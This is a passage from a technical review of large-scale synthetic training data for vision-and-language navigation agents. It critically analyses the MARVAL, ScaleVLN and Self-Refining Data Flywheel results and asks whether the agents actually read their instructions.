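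The agent learns purely by imitation, predicting the next correct move on a given route. It never has to act in the simulator, which makes it practical to train on more than 650 million steps. Kamath and colleagues found that HAMT, the agent that Yang and colleagues later tested with short commands, would have needed rebuilding from scratch to train on 4.2 million instructions.

Pretraining combines four tasks. In two of them, the agent predicts the next move, choosing either from the moves that the graph allows or from all 36 viewing directions plus stopping. In the third, it uses the surrounding text and the views to fill in hidden words, which make up 15% of the instruction. In the fourth, it estimates how much of the route it has completed, in 20 bands. Two of these objectives are directed at language, so the recipe does not test the effect of data volume alone.

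Neither objective forces the agent to use the instruction when it moves. Looking at the room helps the agent restore "sofa" in "walk past the sofa", but the other words also narrow down the answer. The agent can also estimate its progress fairly well by comparing the number of steps it has taken with the length of the text.

Progress prediction was originally tied more closely to the words of the instruction. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gave its progress monitor the agent's attention weights over the instruction. Progress is then easier to estimate if attention moves from the start of the text to the end as the agent travels, and on average it did. When the agent took its most probable move at each step, the monitor raised success in unseen buildings from 42% to 44% but lowered it in seen buildings from 65% to 63%. The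 gain in unseen buildings was larger, from 49% to 57%, when the agent used the estimate to choose among several candidate routes.

This is the Self-Monitoring agent, which Hu and colleagues found did about as well without images as with them. Its attention moved through the text in the right order, but it evidently still didn't depend on seeing the things the text mentions. MARVAL's version ties progress to the text even more loosely, because it estimates progress from a single summary vector instead of the attention weights.

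Kamath and colleagues did not report a version of MARVAL without the word task or the progress task, so their separate contributions are unknown.

After pretraining, the agent was fine-tuned on human instructions alone, first by imitation and then with DAgger, which adds training examples from the agent's own mistakes. When the agent strays from an indirect RxR route, the correct move is to head back to the nearest point on the route. A rule like this would also have given Yu and colleagues the corrections they lacked for their random walks.

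### What each kind of data added

The table shows results for all nine pretrained versions, tested in unseen buildings before fine-tuning. Every version also trained on the human instructions from R2R and RxR. "Older" refers to the Speaker-Follower set, and "views" refers to the synthesized panoramas.

| Added training data | Model | RxR SR (%) | RxR nDTW (%) | R2R SR (%) | R2R SPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
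| None | Base | 23.2 | 40.1 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Older | Base | 25.0 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Older, Marky-Matterport | Base | 45.0 | 56.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| Marky-Matterport | Base | 50.2 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 46.5 |
| Older, Marky-Matterport, views | Base | 50.9 | 61.6 | 52.2 | 49.0 |
| Older, Marky-Matterport, Marky-Gibson | Base | 55.6 | 64.4 | 52.5 | 47.9 |
| Older, Marky-Matterport, Marky-Gibson, views | Base | 55.9 | 65.1 | 54.2 | 50.1 |
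| Older, Marky-Matterport, Marky-Gibson, views | Large | 58.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 | 52.8 |
| Marky-Matterport, Marky-Gibson, views | Large | 59.4 | 67.0 | 57.4 | 54.6 |

On RxR, the older instructions raised success by about 2 points and Marky's raised it by 27. On R2R, the gains were about 8 and 17 points. Kamath and colleagues concluded that agents learn to follow instructions better when the generated instructions are better, which is consistent with the tests on people.

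The difference is real, but it can't be attributed to instruction quality alone. The Marky set is almost six times as large as the older one, its routes are nearly twice as long, and its text is in the three languages of the RxR test, while the older text is all in English. No two runs use the same number of instructions and differ only in instruction quality.

Mixing the two sets gives better evidence on quality. When Kamath and colleagues added the older instructions to Marky's, the success rate fell from 50.2% to 45.0% on RxR and from 50.0% to 40.3% on R2R. The falls were larger in seen buildings, from 64.8% to 48.5% and from 67.2% to 48.7%. The agent did worse with more data, so volume cannot explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues attributed it to noise in the older text.

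It is surprising that about 14% of the training pairs hurt performance so much, and that the effect was larger on R2R. This may be because the older instructions, at about 21 English words each, resemble R2R's human instructions much more than Marky's long ones do. An agent that learns to distrust short instructions would do worst on R2R. The harm also shrank as the amount of other data grew. In the large model, where the older set was only about 4% of the pairs, leaving it out gained 1.1 points on RxR and 1.8 on R2R.

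Kamath and colleagues report that adding the Gibson data raised scores by 11 points on RxR and 12 on R2R, but both runs in that comparison included the older instructions. The version with Gibson beat a run that used only Marky's Matterport3D instructions by 5.4 points on RxR and 2.5 on R2R. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from diluting the poor older instructions. No reported run trains a base model on both Marky sets without the older instructions or the synthesized views. The Gibson data also added new buildings and new instructions at the same time, so the runs can't separate their effects. In 2023, ScaleVLN instead used a simple generator in many more buildings.

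The synthesized views added 6 points on RxR and 12 on R2R without the new Gibson buildings, but less than 1 and about 2 with them. This is presumably because the views and the buildings both show the agent rooms from more positions.

### Results on the benchmarks

On RxR, the finished agent beat the previous best system, EnvEdit, which was an ensemble of three agents. In seen buildings, it raised nDTW from 71.1 to 79.1. In the unseen test buildings, it raised nDTW only from 64.6 to 66.8 and the success rate from 60.4% to 60.7%. Most of the improvement was therefore in buildings where MARVAL had trained, even though it had trained in 552 of them.

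MARVAL succeeded in 62% of the R2R test episodes, compared with 65% for HAMT and 68% for EnvEdit. Kamath and colleagues attributed the lower success rate to Marky's training on RxR, whose instructions describe objects in more detail.

The MARVAL agent also trained on Marky instructions for routes in the test buildings, without any human-written text. Its nDTW there rose to 68.6 and its success rate to 61.8%. Such training is useful for a robot that will stay in one building, but it gives up the separation between training and test buildings.

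In unseen RxR buildings, MARVAL completed more routes without a wrong step than human followers did. People still reached the goal more often, 94.5% of the time compared with 64.8% for MARVAL, because they recovered from their mistakes. In one failure that Kamath and colleagues illustrate, the agent followed about three quarters of the instruction, went wrong where the text mentions a single chair, and never found the table with a book and a pen. To recover, a follower has to notice that the room does not match the text. MARVAL may be poor at noticing this, or it may just be poor at finding its way back.

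### Does better text mean that the agent reads?

If an agent's moves did not depend on its instructions at all, it would gain nothing from more accurate ones. The fall in success after adding the older text is therefore some evidence that MARVAL learned from the words. The fine-tuning results are further evidence. Kamath and colleagues updated only the vectors that represent words and froze the rest of the transformer, and imitation training alone raised success in unseen buildings from 59.4% to 63.7% on RxR and from 57.4% to 63.0% on R2R. Updating those vectors could produce these gains only if the text input affects the agent's moves. However, changing the vectors for very common words could also alter a general habit, such as how soon the agent stops, without making it more responsive to what a particular instruction says.

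Neither argument identifies which words the agent uses. Marky gets most turns right, so an agent that followed only direction words would also prefer it to a generator that confuses left and right. Wang and colleagues' test of HAMT suggests that this may be a large part of the story. They gave people and HAMT the same kinds of instructions for RxR routes in unseen buildings:

| Instructions | People, SR (%) | HAMT, SR (%) |
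|---|---|---|
| Marky, with only the view towards the next viewpoint | 53.3 | 53.6 |
| Marky, with detected landmarks | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| Marky, with landmarks taken from human recordings | 63.3 | 56.4 |
| Human | 78.4 | 56.5 |

HAMT does need usable text, since it succeeded only 29.6% of the time with instructions from a retrained Speaker-Follower generator. Once the text was usable, further improvements hardly helped HAMT, though they helped people a great deal. Marky's faults reduced people's success rate by about a fifth. The same proportional drop would have lowered HAMT to about 44%, but it stayed at 55.7%.

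Wang and colleagues took the near-equal scores as a sign of Marky's quality, but the scores are equally a sign that HAMT makes little use of the details Marky gets wrong, which are mostly descriptions of landmarks. This agrees with HAMT's weak response to object names in the test by Yang and colleagues. HAMT might also fail on the routes that Marky describes badly even with good instructions, which would hide some of the effect of Marky's errors.

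The same may not be true of MARVAL. Zhu and colleagues found that losing direction words hurt agents trained on RxR's English instructions more than agents trained on R2R, which suggests that these words matter more when routes are less direct. By contrast, *Which way is 'right'?* (2023) examined R2R models that see several complete routes and pick the one that best fits the instruction. Swapping "left" and "right" hardly changed their results, and only hiding nouns hurt them much. Agents with good scores can evidently neglect quite different parts of an instruction.

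Kamath and colleagues report no run with blank or altered instructions in the main text or the appendix. Zhao and colleagues had already tested people on altered instructions. Besides swapping nouns, they altered direction words, which cut success by 16.2 points, and removed, repeated or reordered steps, which cut it by 12.5 points. Running MARVAL on instructions altered in the same way would have shown whether it also depends on these details. A test at forks would have worked particularly well on the base models trained with no added data, with Marky-Matterport, and with both Marky-Matterport and Marky-Gibson. These models share one design and one set of training tasks, while the amount of data grows from 93,000 instructions to more than four million.

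## Many more buildings with simple instructions: ScaleVLN (2023)

MARVAL depended on Marky, an unusually good instruction generator that was not public. In *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used a small, older generator that anyone could run and focused mainly on the buildings. Their ScaleVLN dataset has 4.9 million pairs from 1,291 buildings, and an existing navigator trained on it reached 80% success on the R2R test. They also varied the buildings, routes, images and text separately, so their results show more clearly than MARVAL's where the improvement came from.

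### From scans to instructions

ScaleVLN used 800 buildings from HM3D, a collection of 1,000 scanned buildings, and the 491 Gibson buildings that MARVAL had used. Together they have more than 150,000 square metres of walkable floor, about 7.5 times as much as the 61 R2R training buildings.

To make a navigation graph, ScaleVLN scattered viewpoints over the whole floor, at least 0.4 metres apart, then merged neighbouring points with a distance threshold of 1 metre. This left viewpoints near the middle of open spaces. It then linked random viewpoints within 5 metres of each other, up to five links each, and applied an existing procedure to make every link walkable and every viewpoint reachable. The average link is 1.41 metres long.

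The quality of the navigation graphs mattered. *Learning from Unlabeled 3D Environments for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) had already built graphs for HM3D, but Wang and colleagues found that 29% of the links went through obstacles. With routes from those graphs, the navigator's success rate in unseen buildings was 72.8%, compared with 72.9% without any HM3D data. Routes from the new graphs, in the same 800 buildings, raised it to 76.0%. Oddly, the highest success rate in seen buildings in the ScaleVLN paper, 84.4%, came from the older graphs.

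Images rendered from 3D scans often have holes and smears. Wang and colleagues trained a generative image model on pairs of rendered images and real photographs from Matterport3D, then used it to repair the images of the added buildings. With HM3D alone, the repairs raised success in unseen buildings from 76.0% to 76.6%. The repairs helped more with Gibson, whose scans are worse. Adding the 491 Gibson buildings with unrepaired images lowered success slightly, to 76.3%, while adding them with repaired images raised it to 78.1%.

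ScaleVLN collected every shortest route with three to five intermediate viewpoints, or four to six steps, the same range as in R2R. This produced 2.89 million routes in HM3D and 2.05 million in Gibson. MARVAL's routes were less direct because they included detours through a third viewpoint.

ScaleVLN's instructions came from the instruction generator of EnvDrop, a 2019 navigation system. The generator is a small recurrent network (an LSTM) trained on R2R's human-written instructions, and it produced one instruction per route. Its text is very repetitive and uses only 172 different words by a later count, whereas the earlier HM3D dataset used 1,696 in its 217,703 instructions.

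Wang and colleagues used DUET, the navigator from *Think Global, Act Local* (2022). DUET builds a map as it moves and can choose any viewpoint it has seen but not visited, so a single decision can take it back to a junction where it went wrong. They pretrained it to predict the next move and fill in hidden words, then fine-tuned it with DAgger, as Kamath and colleagues had done with MARVAL.

### Buildings against samples

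Every run in the next table used R2R and PREVALENT for pretraining and R2R alone for fine-tuning. PREVALENT is an older synthetic set with about 178,000 routes in the R2R training buildings. The runs differ only in the HM3D data added for pretraining.

| New buildings | New routes | Routes per building | SR seen (%) | SR unseen (%) | SPL unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 76.9 | 72.9 | 62.8 |
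| 200 | 700,000 | 3,500 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 64.6 |
| 400 | 700,000 | 1,750 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 65.3 |
| 800 | 700,000 | 875 | 83.4 | 76.3 | 66.0 |
| 800 | 1.4 million | 1,750 | 80.7 | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| 800 | 2.9 million | 3,600 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |

Increasing the number of buildings from 200 to 800 while keeping the number of routes at 700,000 raised success in unseen buildings by 1.4 points. Quadrupling the routes across 800 buildings added only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that the number of buildings has a stronger effect than the number of samples.

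This is plausible, since thousands of shortest routes in one building overlap heavily, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The unseen split has 2,349 instructions, so each success rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. The 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. The 1.4-point difference is more believable because the 400-building run falls in between. Contrary to the conclusion, SPL rose more with four times the routes (1.7 points) than with four times the buildings (1.4 points). More routes in the same buildings apparently made the agent's paths more direct, even if it did not succeed more often.

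Adding routes also doesn't by itself lengthen training. Pretraining used 20,000 batches of 256 examples, or about 5.1 million examples in total. If every run followed this schedule, the agents with 700,000 new routes saw each one several times, while the agent with 2.9 million saw many of them only once or twice.

### How much the text mattered

Wang and colleagues compared their LSTM generator with a fine-tuned GPT-2, a larger language model. The LSTM scored 27.7 and GPT-2 scored 24.4 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references. Navigators trained on the two sets of instructions did about equally well in unseen buildings, succeeding 76.6% of the time with the LSTM's and 75.8% with GPT-2's. Both generators were weak, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much good instructions would help. Wang and colleagues called the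 instructions low quality and expected better ones to improve navigation.

Other experiments show that R2R pretraining needs little of the instruction text. In *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023), Zhu, Singh and colleagues corrupted the instructions used to pretrain HAMT, then fine-tuned the model on intact human-written ones. The table shows its success in unseen buildings.

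| Instructions in pretraining | R2R SR (%) | RxR SR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 57.8 | 51.4 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| All words shuffled | 55.9 | 41.3 |
| Instructions from other routes | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| Empty | 27.2 | – |
| No pretraining | 45.8 | 34.7 |

On R2R, shuffling the words in the pretraining instructions did almost no harm, and even pretraining with instructions from the wrong routes was better than no pretraining. Pretraining HAMT on human-written instructions alone gave a 53.7% success rate. Machine-written instructions gave 53.5% with a set of the same size and 57.7% with the full set. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the number of routes matters more than the quality of the text. However, HAMT was still fine-tuned on correct instructions and may have learned to use them at that stage.

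Shuffling all the words lowered scores on RxR by 10 points. RxR's longer instructions and less predictable routes evidently make the wording matter more. This fits the MARVAL results, where Marky's text helped more on RxR than on R2R. Wang and colleagues did not report results on RxR, so their finding that a simple generator is good enough applies only to R2R and similar tasks.

The masked-word task looks at first like better evidence that language mattered. Wang and colleagues pretrained DUET with different combinations of tasks:

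| Pretraining tasks | SR seen (%) | SR unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 62.6 |
| Hidden words | 74.9 | 69.1 |
| Next move | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| Next move and hidden words | 79.2 | 76.6 |

Training the agent to predict hidden words as well as its next move raised success by 2.4 points in unseen buildings but lowered it by 1.4 points in seen ones. One explanation is that the agent learned to connect words with views, and that this carried over to new buildings better than its memory of the old ones.

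The task may not require that connection, though. Zhu and colleagues measured how often HAMT restored hidden words in R2R's human-written instructions. It restored 73.7% of them after normal pretraining, and 73.0% after pretraining with instructions taken from other routes, which made the views useless as clues. HAMT was therefore guessing the words almost entirely from the rest of the sentence. Guessing should be even easier with ScaleVLN's instructions because their vocabulary is so small. The 2.4 points may therefore reflect a greater familiarity with how instructions are worded, which is useful, rather than better grounding.

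General knowledge of language did not help either. DUET succeeded 75.0% of the time in unseen buildings when its language component started from BERT, a model trained on ordinary text, compared with 75.7% when that component started from random values. Starting from LXMERT, a model trained on text and images together, gave 76.6%.

ScaleVLN also improved results on CVDN, a benchmark in which the agent must work out where to go from a dialogue between two people and is scored on its progress towards the goal in metres. DUET pretrained on ScaleVLN averaged 6.97 metres on the test set, compared with 5.58 for HAMT, the previous best. Since the new instructions look nothing like dialogue, Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that a shortage of visual data was the main bottleneck. They may be right, but they did not report DUET's score on CVDN without ScaleVLN, so some of the improvement may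 come from switching from HAMT to DUET.

### Closing the gap between seen and unseen buildings

Researchers usually use synthetic data only in pretraining, then fine-tune the navigator on human-written instructions in the 61 R2R buildings. Wang and colleagues tried using synthetic data in fine-tuning too. This table lists the data they added to R2R, which every run used in both stages.

| Added in pretraining | Added in fine-tuning | SR seen (%) | SR unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
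|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 69.8 | 65.3 | 4.6 |
| PREVALENT | Nothing | 76.9 | 72.9 | 4.0 |
| HM3D | Nothing | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.1 |
| PREVALENT, HM3D | Nothing | 79.2 | 76.6 | 2.7 |
| PREVALENT, HM3D | PREVALENT | 80.5 | 75.8 | 4.7 |
| PREVALENT, HM3D | HM3D | 80.0 | 79.1 | 0.9 |
| PREVALENT, HM3D | PREVALENT, HM3D | 80.7 | 77.1 | 3.6 |

Keeping the HM3D data in fine-tuning raised success in unseen buildings from 76.6% to 79.1% and cut the gap between seen and unseen buildings to less than a point. With 1,020 instructions in the seen split, the gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its exact size is unreliable. Across runs, though, the gap clearly widened when fine-tuning included synthetic routes in the old buildings and narrowed when it included routes in new ones. The gap also disappeared when the agent pretrained on HM3D without PREVALENT, though its success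 rate was lower, at 75%.

This is expected if the gap measures how much the agent depends on remembered buildings. An agent that continues to train in hundreds of buildings during fine-tuning cannot do well by remembering 61 of them. ScaleVLN is the strongest evidence so far that adding buildings removes this shortcut.

The best version was also pretrained on the Gibson data, used a larger image model and was trained on altered images. It succeeded 81% of the time on both validation splits and 80% on the test split, compared with 86% for people, who had a narrower view of their surroundings. The paper's abstract reports an 11-point improvement over the original DUET, which reached 69%, but the best previous system, BEVBert, had reached 73%. In another 6% of test episodes, the agent passed within 3 metres of the goal but did not stop there.

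These were the leading results in July 2023, but later systems have surpassed them. On R2R-CE, HAMT trained with ScaleVLN stopped an average of 4.8 metres from the goal in unseen buildings. By July 2026, *HAM-VLN* (2026), which uses a general multimodal model with no navigation training, had reduced this to 3.9 metres, and the best systems trained for navigation had higher success rates than HAM-VLN.

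### Can habit explain 80%?

Closing the gap between seen and unseen buildings does not show that an agent uses its instructions. The random-heading rule that Thomason and colleagues tested had almost no gap, because it uses neither memory nor language. Zhang and colleagues closed the gap just by changing the visual features. They also found that the instructions for seen and unseen buildings were about equally similar to the training instructions. Differences in language had not caused the gap, so there is no reason to think that closing it required better use of language.

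An agent can do almost as well in unseen buildings as in seen ones and still navigate poorly. Wang and colleagues trained Seq2Seq, the simple agent from the original R2R paper, on ScaleVLN instead of PREVALENT. Its success rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5% in unseen buildings and fell from 58.2% to 49.9% in seen ones. This narrowed the gap from 21 points to 2, but the agent still failed more than half the time in both.

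An exploration prior that applies to every building would have the same effect. ScaleVLN's routes are all shortest paths of four to six steps, like R2R's, so a habit of heading down the hallway and stopping after about five steps works equally well in training and testing. As the earlier fork example showed, adding buildings under the same sampling rule does not remove a general preference for some exits. Wang and colleagues did not measure how evenly their routes use the exits.

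Most R2R moves are predictable without the instruction. When Zhu and colleagues pretrained HAMT on empty instructions, it predicted the correct next move in unseen buildings 63.4% of the time, compared with 73.1% with intact instructions.

The first argument for the opposite view is the size of the score, since an agent has to get several moves in a row right and agents without language have never come close to 80%. The habit-based rule that Ku and colleagues tested fell far short, even with the first step given. On R2R-CE, Krantz and colleagues trained an agent without instructions that reached 17%, though their full agent reached only 20%. *Which way is 'right'?* blanked the instructions of four trained versions of a route-ranking model, and their success fell from 55–61% to 26–32%. Even the lower figures probably overstate what habit can do, because models of this type choose among routes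 that another agent proposed after reading the instruction.

These navigators also show signs of responding to the text. In one example from *Think Global, Act Local*, DUET succeeded with one of three instructions for the same route and failed with the other two. An agent that ignored its text would have done the same thing each time. Yang and colleagues found that HAMT's tendency to stop when told to was about the same on short and long routes, so it was not simply counting steps. However, HAMT had trained on RxR, where route lengths vary much more than in ScaleVLN.

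On R4R, the variant with longer and less direct routes, adding ScaleVLN to HAMT's pretraining raised success from 41.5% to 44.2% and nDTW from 51.2% to 52.8%. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that the agent followed the described path better. The evidence for this is weak, since an agent that gets lost less often will usually match the path better too.

The argument against pure habit is convincing. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on these routes must be getting something from the instructions. What it gets could still be fairly crude, such as the turns and the types of room, with habit filling in the rest. Blanking or swapping parts of the instruction would separate these possibilities:

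| Change to the instruction | Habit alone | Habit plus turns and rooms | Full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the text | Success stays near 80% | Success falls to the level of habit | Success falls to the level of habit |
| Swap "left" and "right" at a fork | Same branch | Other branch | Other branch |
| Swap "bedroom" and "kitchen" | Same branch | Other branch | Other branch |
| Swap "the door by the piano" and "the door by the desk" | Same branch | Same branch | Other branch |

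A blank instruction is the least informative of these tests. It can rule out that the agent navigates by habit alone, but it can't show whether the agent uses all of the instruction or only part of it. An agent that has never seen an empty instruction may also fail just because the input is unfamiliar. Swapped instructions keep the input normal, but the experimenter has to record which branch the agent takes, because a drop in success could also come from confusion.

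Neither the paper nor its appendix reports any of these tests. In 2018, Thomason and colleagues had recommended that all new navigation models come with results for language alone and vision alone. The vision-alone result would at least have shown how well DUET could navigate ScaleVLN's routes without text.

### A later test of the same agent

In *Navigating the Nuances*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) came closer to running the missing experiment. They built NavNuances, a set of 1,787 short instructions that each test one skill, such as "turn left, then walk straight" or "walk past the wooden chess board". They tested both the best ScaleVLN agent and the original DUET on it. The random agent in the table takes five random steps.

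| Success (%) | Random | DUET | DUET with ScaleVLN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, unseen buildings | 15.9 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – |
| Turn left, right or around | 36.8 | 64.8 | 72.9 | 95.8 |
| Go up or down stairs | 11.8 | 76.5 | 84.7 | 94.4 |
| Enter or leave a room | 57.5 | 77.5 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| Walk towards or past a landmark | 30.2 | 35.8 | 29.9 | 89.4 |
| Enter a numbered room along a corridor | 7.7 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 89.1 |

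The agent trained on ScaleVLN scored 7 to 8 points higher than the original DUET on turns, stairs and rooms. On landmarks it scored slightly lower than DUET and no better than the random agent. It also did not improve on numbered rooms, where entering a random room off the corridor would succeed 32% of the time. The two agents share an architecture, so this is a much better comparison than the earlier one between EnvDrop and HAMT, though the ScaleVLN agent also had better image features.

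The landmark result needs some caution. Many tests offered only a few places to go, which is why random steps did so well. The agent also had to finish near the landmark or closer to it than it started. Because it was used to routes of four to six steps, it may have headed the right way but walked too far. If so, the failure reflects an exploration prior as much as poor object recognition. Unfamiliar surroundings probably don't explain much of the failure, because the tests covered all 90 Matterport3D buildings, including the 61 used for training.

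Results on REVERIE, a benchmark where the agent has to find a particular object, also suggest that landmarks benefited less. In unseen validation buildings, the ScaleVLN version of DUET reached the right place 57.0% of the time, up from 47.0%, but identified the right object 35.8% of the time, up from 32.2%. On the test set, the gains were 3.6 points for reaching the right place and 0.7 points for identifying the right object.

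In NavNuances's swap test for direction words, the agent received two instructions from each of 192 starting views, one to turn right and one to turn left, and the test scored only its first move. The ScaleVLN agent succeeded 18.2 points more often on right turns, so in at least 35 of the 192 views it followed the instruction to turn right but not the one to turn left. *Navigating the Nuances* suggests that visual cues may have overridden the command. The agent usually does respond to direction words, but its response also depends on which way it is already inclined to go.

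A navigator built on GPT-4 with vision showed almost the opposite pattern on a sample of about 130 tasks. Without training on R2R, it succeeded on 62.9% of the landmark instructions and 92.7% of the turns, with almost no difference between left and right, but scored only 41.3% on R2R.

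## Filtering and rewriting instructions in a loop: the Self-Refining Data Flywheel (2024 to 2025)

The ScaleVLN experiments always combined synthetic instructions with human-written ones, so they could not show how much an agent learns from the synthetic ones alone. In *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues, several of whom had also built ScaleVLN, trained a navigator on one dataset at a time and tested it on R2R in unseen buildings.

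| Only training data | Instructions | Buildings | SR unseen (%) | SPL unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, written by people | 14,000 | 61 | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| PREVALENT | 1.0 million | 60 | 67.1 | 54.8 |
| ScaleVLN | 4.9 million | 800 | 63.9 | 50.1 |

ScaleVLN has about 350 times as many instructions as R2R, yet the agent trained on it scored 5.8 points lower on SPL than the agent trained on R2R. Its success rate was only 2 points lower, which could be chance, so the main difference was that it took less direct routes. The R2R agent had an advantage because its training instructions are in the same style as the test instructions. The ScaleVLN run may also have used less data than the 350-fold ratio suggests, because the dataset's 800 HM3D buildings account for only 2.9 million of its pairs.

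Poorly written instructions are still a plausible cause. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, people following instructions from EnvDrop, the generator behind ScaleVLN, reached the goal 42.3% of the time in unseen buildings.

### How the loop works

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the instructions with a Self-Refining Data Flywheel (SRDF). A generator writes instructions, a navigator tries to follow them, and the result determines which ones to keep. In their ICLR 2025 slides, they explain that this replaces a difficult comparison between a text and a route with an easy one between two routes.

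The loop starts with R2R's 14,039 human-written training instructions and 3.07 million routes that need instructions. About 178,000 of these routes are in Matterport3D buildings, and the other 2.89 million are ScaleVLN's HM3D routes. The steps are:

1. Train a generator on the human-written instructions.
2. Write instructions for every route. For the navigator, the generator writes several per route, choosing words partly at random. For the next generator, it writes one per route by always choosing the most probable next word.
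3. Pretrain a navigator on the varied instructions, then fine-tune it on R2R.
4. Run this navigator on all the generated instructions and compare its paths with the original routes. Keep an instruction for the next generator if the navigator's SPL is 1, and keep one for the next navigator if nDTW is at least 0.9.
5. Train the next generator on R2R and the instructions that passed the SPL test.
6. Use the new generator to rewrite the navigator instructions that failed and to write a new most-probable instruction for every route. Then return to step 3.

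The navigator's dataset stays the same size in every round. An instruction that passes the filter stays in the dataset permanently and is not checked again. A rewritten instruction goes into training before any navigator has tried to follow it, so the final dataset is only partly filtered.

The generator is Mantis, an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images mixed together. Wang and colleagues froze its original weights and trained a small set of added ones. For each viewpoint on a route, Mantis receives the views on arrival and departure, each followed by the movement in words, such as a left turn of 33 degrees. Wang and colleagues scored the generated text with SPICE, which compares its objects, attributes and relations with those in human-written references, and SPICE-D, a version from *Kefa* (2023) that also counts directions. The format helped with directions, as SPICE-D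 was 24.4 with images alone, 27.1 with the movements listed separately after the images, and 28.4 with each movement beside its image.

The navigator is DUET, as in ScaleVLN, but with image features from a larger model.

### Twenty million instructions

After three rounds, the navigator's dataset had 19.5 million instructions, with six for each HM3D route and twelve for each Matterport3D route. Wang and colleagues added about 0.9 million most-probable instructions that had passed the filter. The whole set, which they call SRDF-20M, covers 860 buildings.

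| Dataset | Who or what wrote the text | Instructions | Different words | Average words per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | People | 14,039 | 3,063 | 26 |
| RxR, English | People | 26,464 | 7,249 | 102 |
| PREVALENT | Generator | 1.07 million | 993 | 24 |
| Marky, English | Generator | 333,777 | 2,231 | 99 |
| HM3D dataset of 2022 | Generator | 217,703 | 1,696 | 21 |
| ScaleVLN | Generator | 4.94 million | 172 | 22 |
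| SRDF-20M | Generator | 20.4 million | 10,363 | 24 |

SRDF-20M has more than three times the vocabulary of R2R, but it is also far larger, with roughly 490 million words of text compared with about 370,000 in R2R's training set. Rare words accumulate as a collection grows, so the larger vocabulary doesn't mean that SRDF-20M's instructions are richer than human ones. The comparison with ScaleVLN is more informative, because ScaleVLN had millions of instructions and still used very few distinct words.

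Most of the new words probably come from the language model inside Mantis, which was trained on far more text than R2R contains. On a route through a dentist's office, ScaleVLN's instruction mentions a table, some chairs and a sink, while SRDF's mentions the dental chair. Other SRDF instructions name a grandfather clock or quote the words on a wall. A navigator that uses such details could pick the correct branch at a fork where both branches have a table.

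### How much the loop added

The next table shows results on R2R in unseen buildings. The first row is DUET trained with ScaleVLN's HM3D data and PREVALENT, using the same image features as SRDF. The SPICE score in that row is EnvDrop's.

| Stage | SR (%) | SPL (%) | SPICE of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older instructions | 78.6 | 69.9 | 21.8 |
| Round 1 | 82.4 | 75.9 | 23.7 |
| Round 2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 25.2 |
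| Round 3 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 25.7 |

Most of the navigator's improvement came in round 1, before any filtering. That round accounts for 3.8 of the 5.8 points gained in success rate and 6.0 of the 7.7 points in SPL. It replaced EnvDrop with a much stronger generator and gave the navigator six instructions per HM3D route instead of one.

Filtering and rewriting raised the success rate by another 2.0 points over two rounds. Each success rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and Wang and colleagues report single runs, so neither round's gain is convincing alone. The third navigator also started from the second one's pretrained weights, so some of its improvement may come from longer training.

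A separate experiment gives better evidence that the text itself matters. Wang and colleagues trained DUET on routes in the Matterport3D buildings, with text from either PREVALENT or SRDF's second-round generator, and varied the number of instructions per route.

| Instructions per route | PREVALENT, SR unseen (%) | SRDF, SR unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.9 | 73.9 |
| 3 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| 6 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
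| 12 | – | 77.1 |

This experiment varies instruction quality while keeping the amount of data fixed, which the MARVAL runs never did. The two sets seem to use the same routes, about 178,000 of them. SRDF's advantage grew from 2.0 points with one instruction per route to 4.1 with six. An agent that ignored its instructions could not benefit from better wording on the same routes, so DUET must have learned something from the words. Adding more instructions per route also helped much more when the instructions were good, although the benefit stopped at about six. The experiment does not show which words DUET used.

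The generator also improved as Wang and colleagues added filtered instructions from more HM3D buildings. Its SPICE score was 23.7 without them, 23.9 with 100 buildings, 24.6 with 400 and 25.2 with 800. They divided one filtered set by building, so more buildings presumably also meant more instructions, and we can't tell which helped. Adding unfiltered text lowered SPICE slightly, to 23.5 with ScaleVLN and 23.6 with PREVALENT.

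### Other benchmarks

After fine-tuning on each benchmark, the navigator outperformed earlier systems on most navigation measures. On the English part of RxR, it succeeded 78.8% of the time in unseen buildings, compared with 72.9% for the best earlier agent, and its nDTW was 74.4, compared with 70.9. On the dialogue benchmark CVDN, its average progress towards the goal was 8.19 metres, up from 7.90. On the R2R-CE test, its success rate was 64%, up from 59%.

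The largest gain was on R4R, which has long, indirect routes. Success there rose from 47.8% to 64.4%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that SRDF helps the agent follow instructions step by step, but the path scores support this less strongly. The agent's nDTW was 56.5, compared with 54.0 for VER, an earlier agent with a 47% success rate.

Another score, sDTW, is nDTW with every failed episode counted as zero. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average nDTW of the successful episodes:

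$$\text{SRDF: } \frac{44.6}{64.4}\approx 0.69, \qquad \text{VER: } \frac{33.0}{47.0}\approx 0.70.$$

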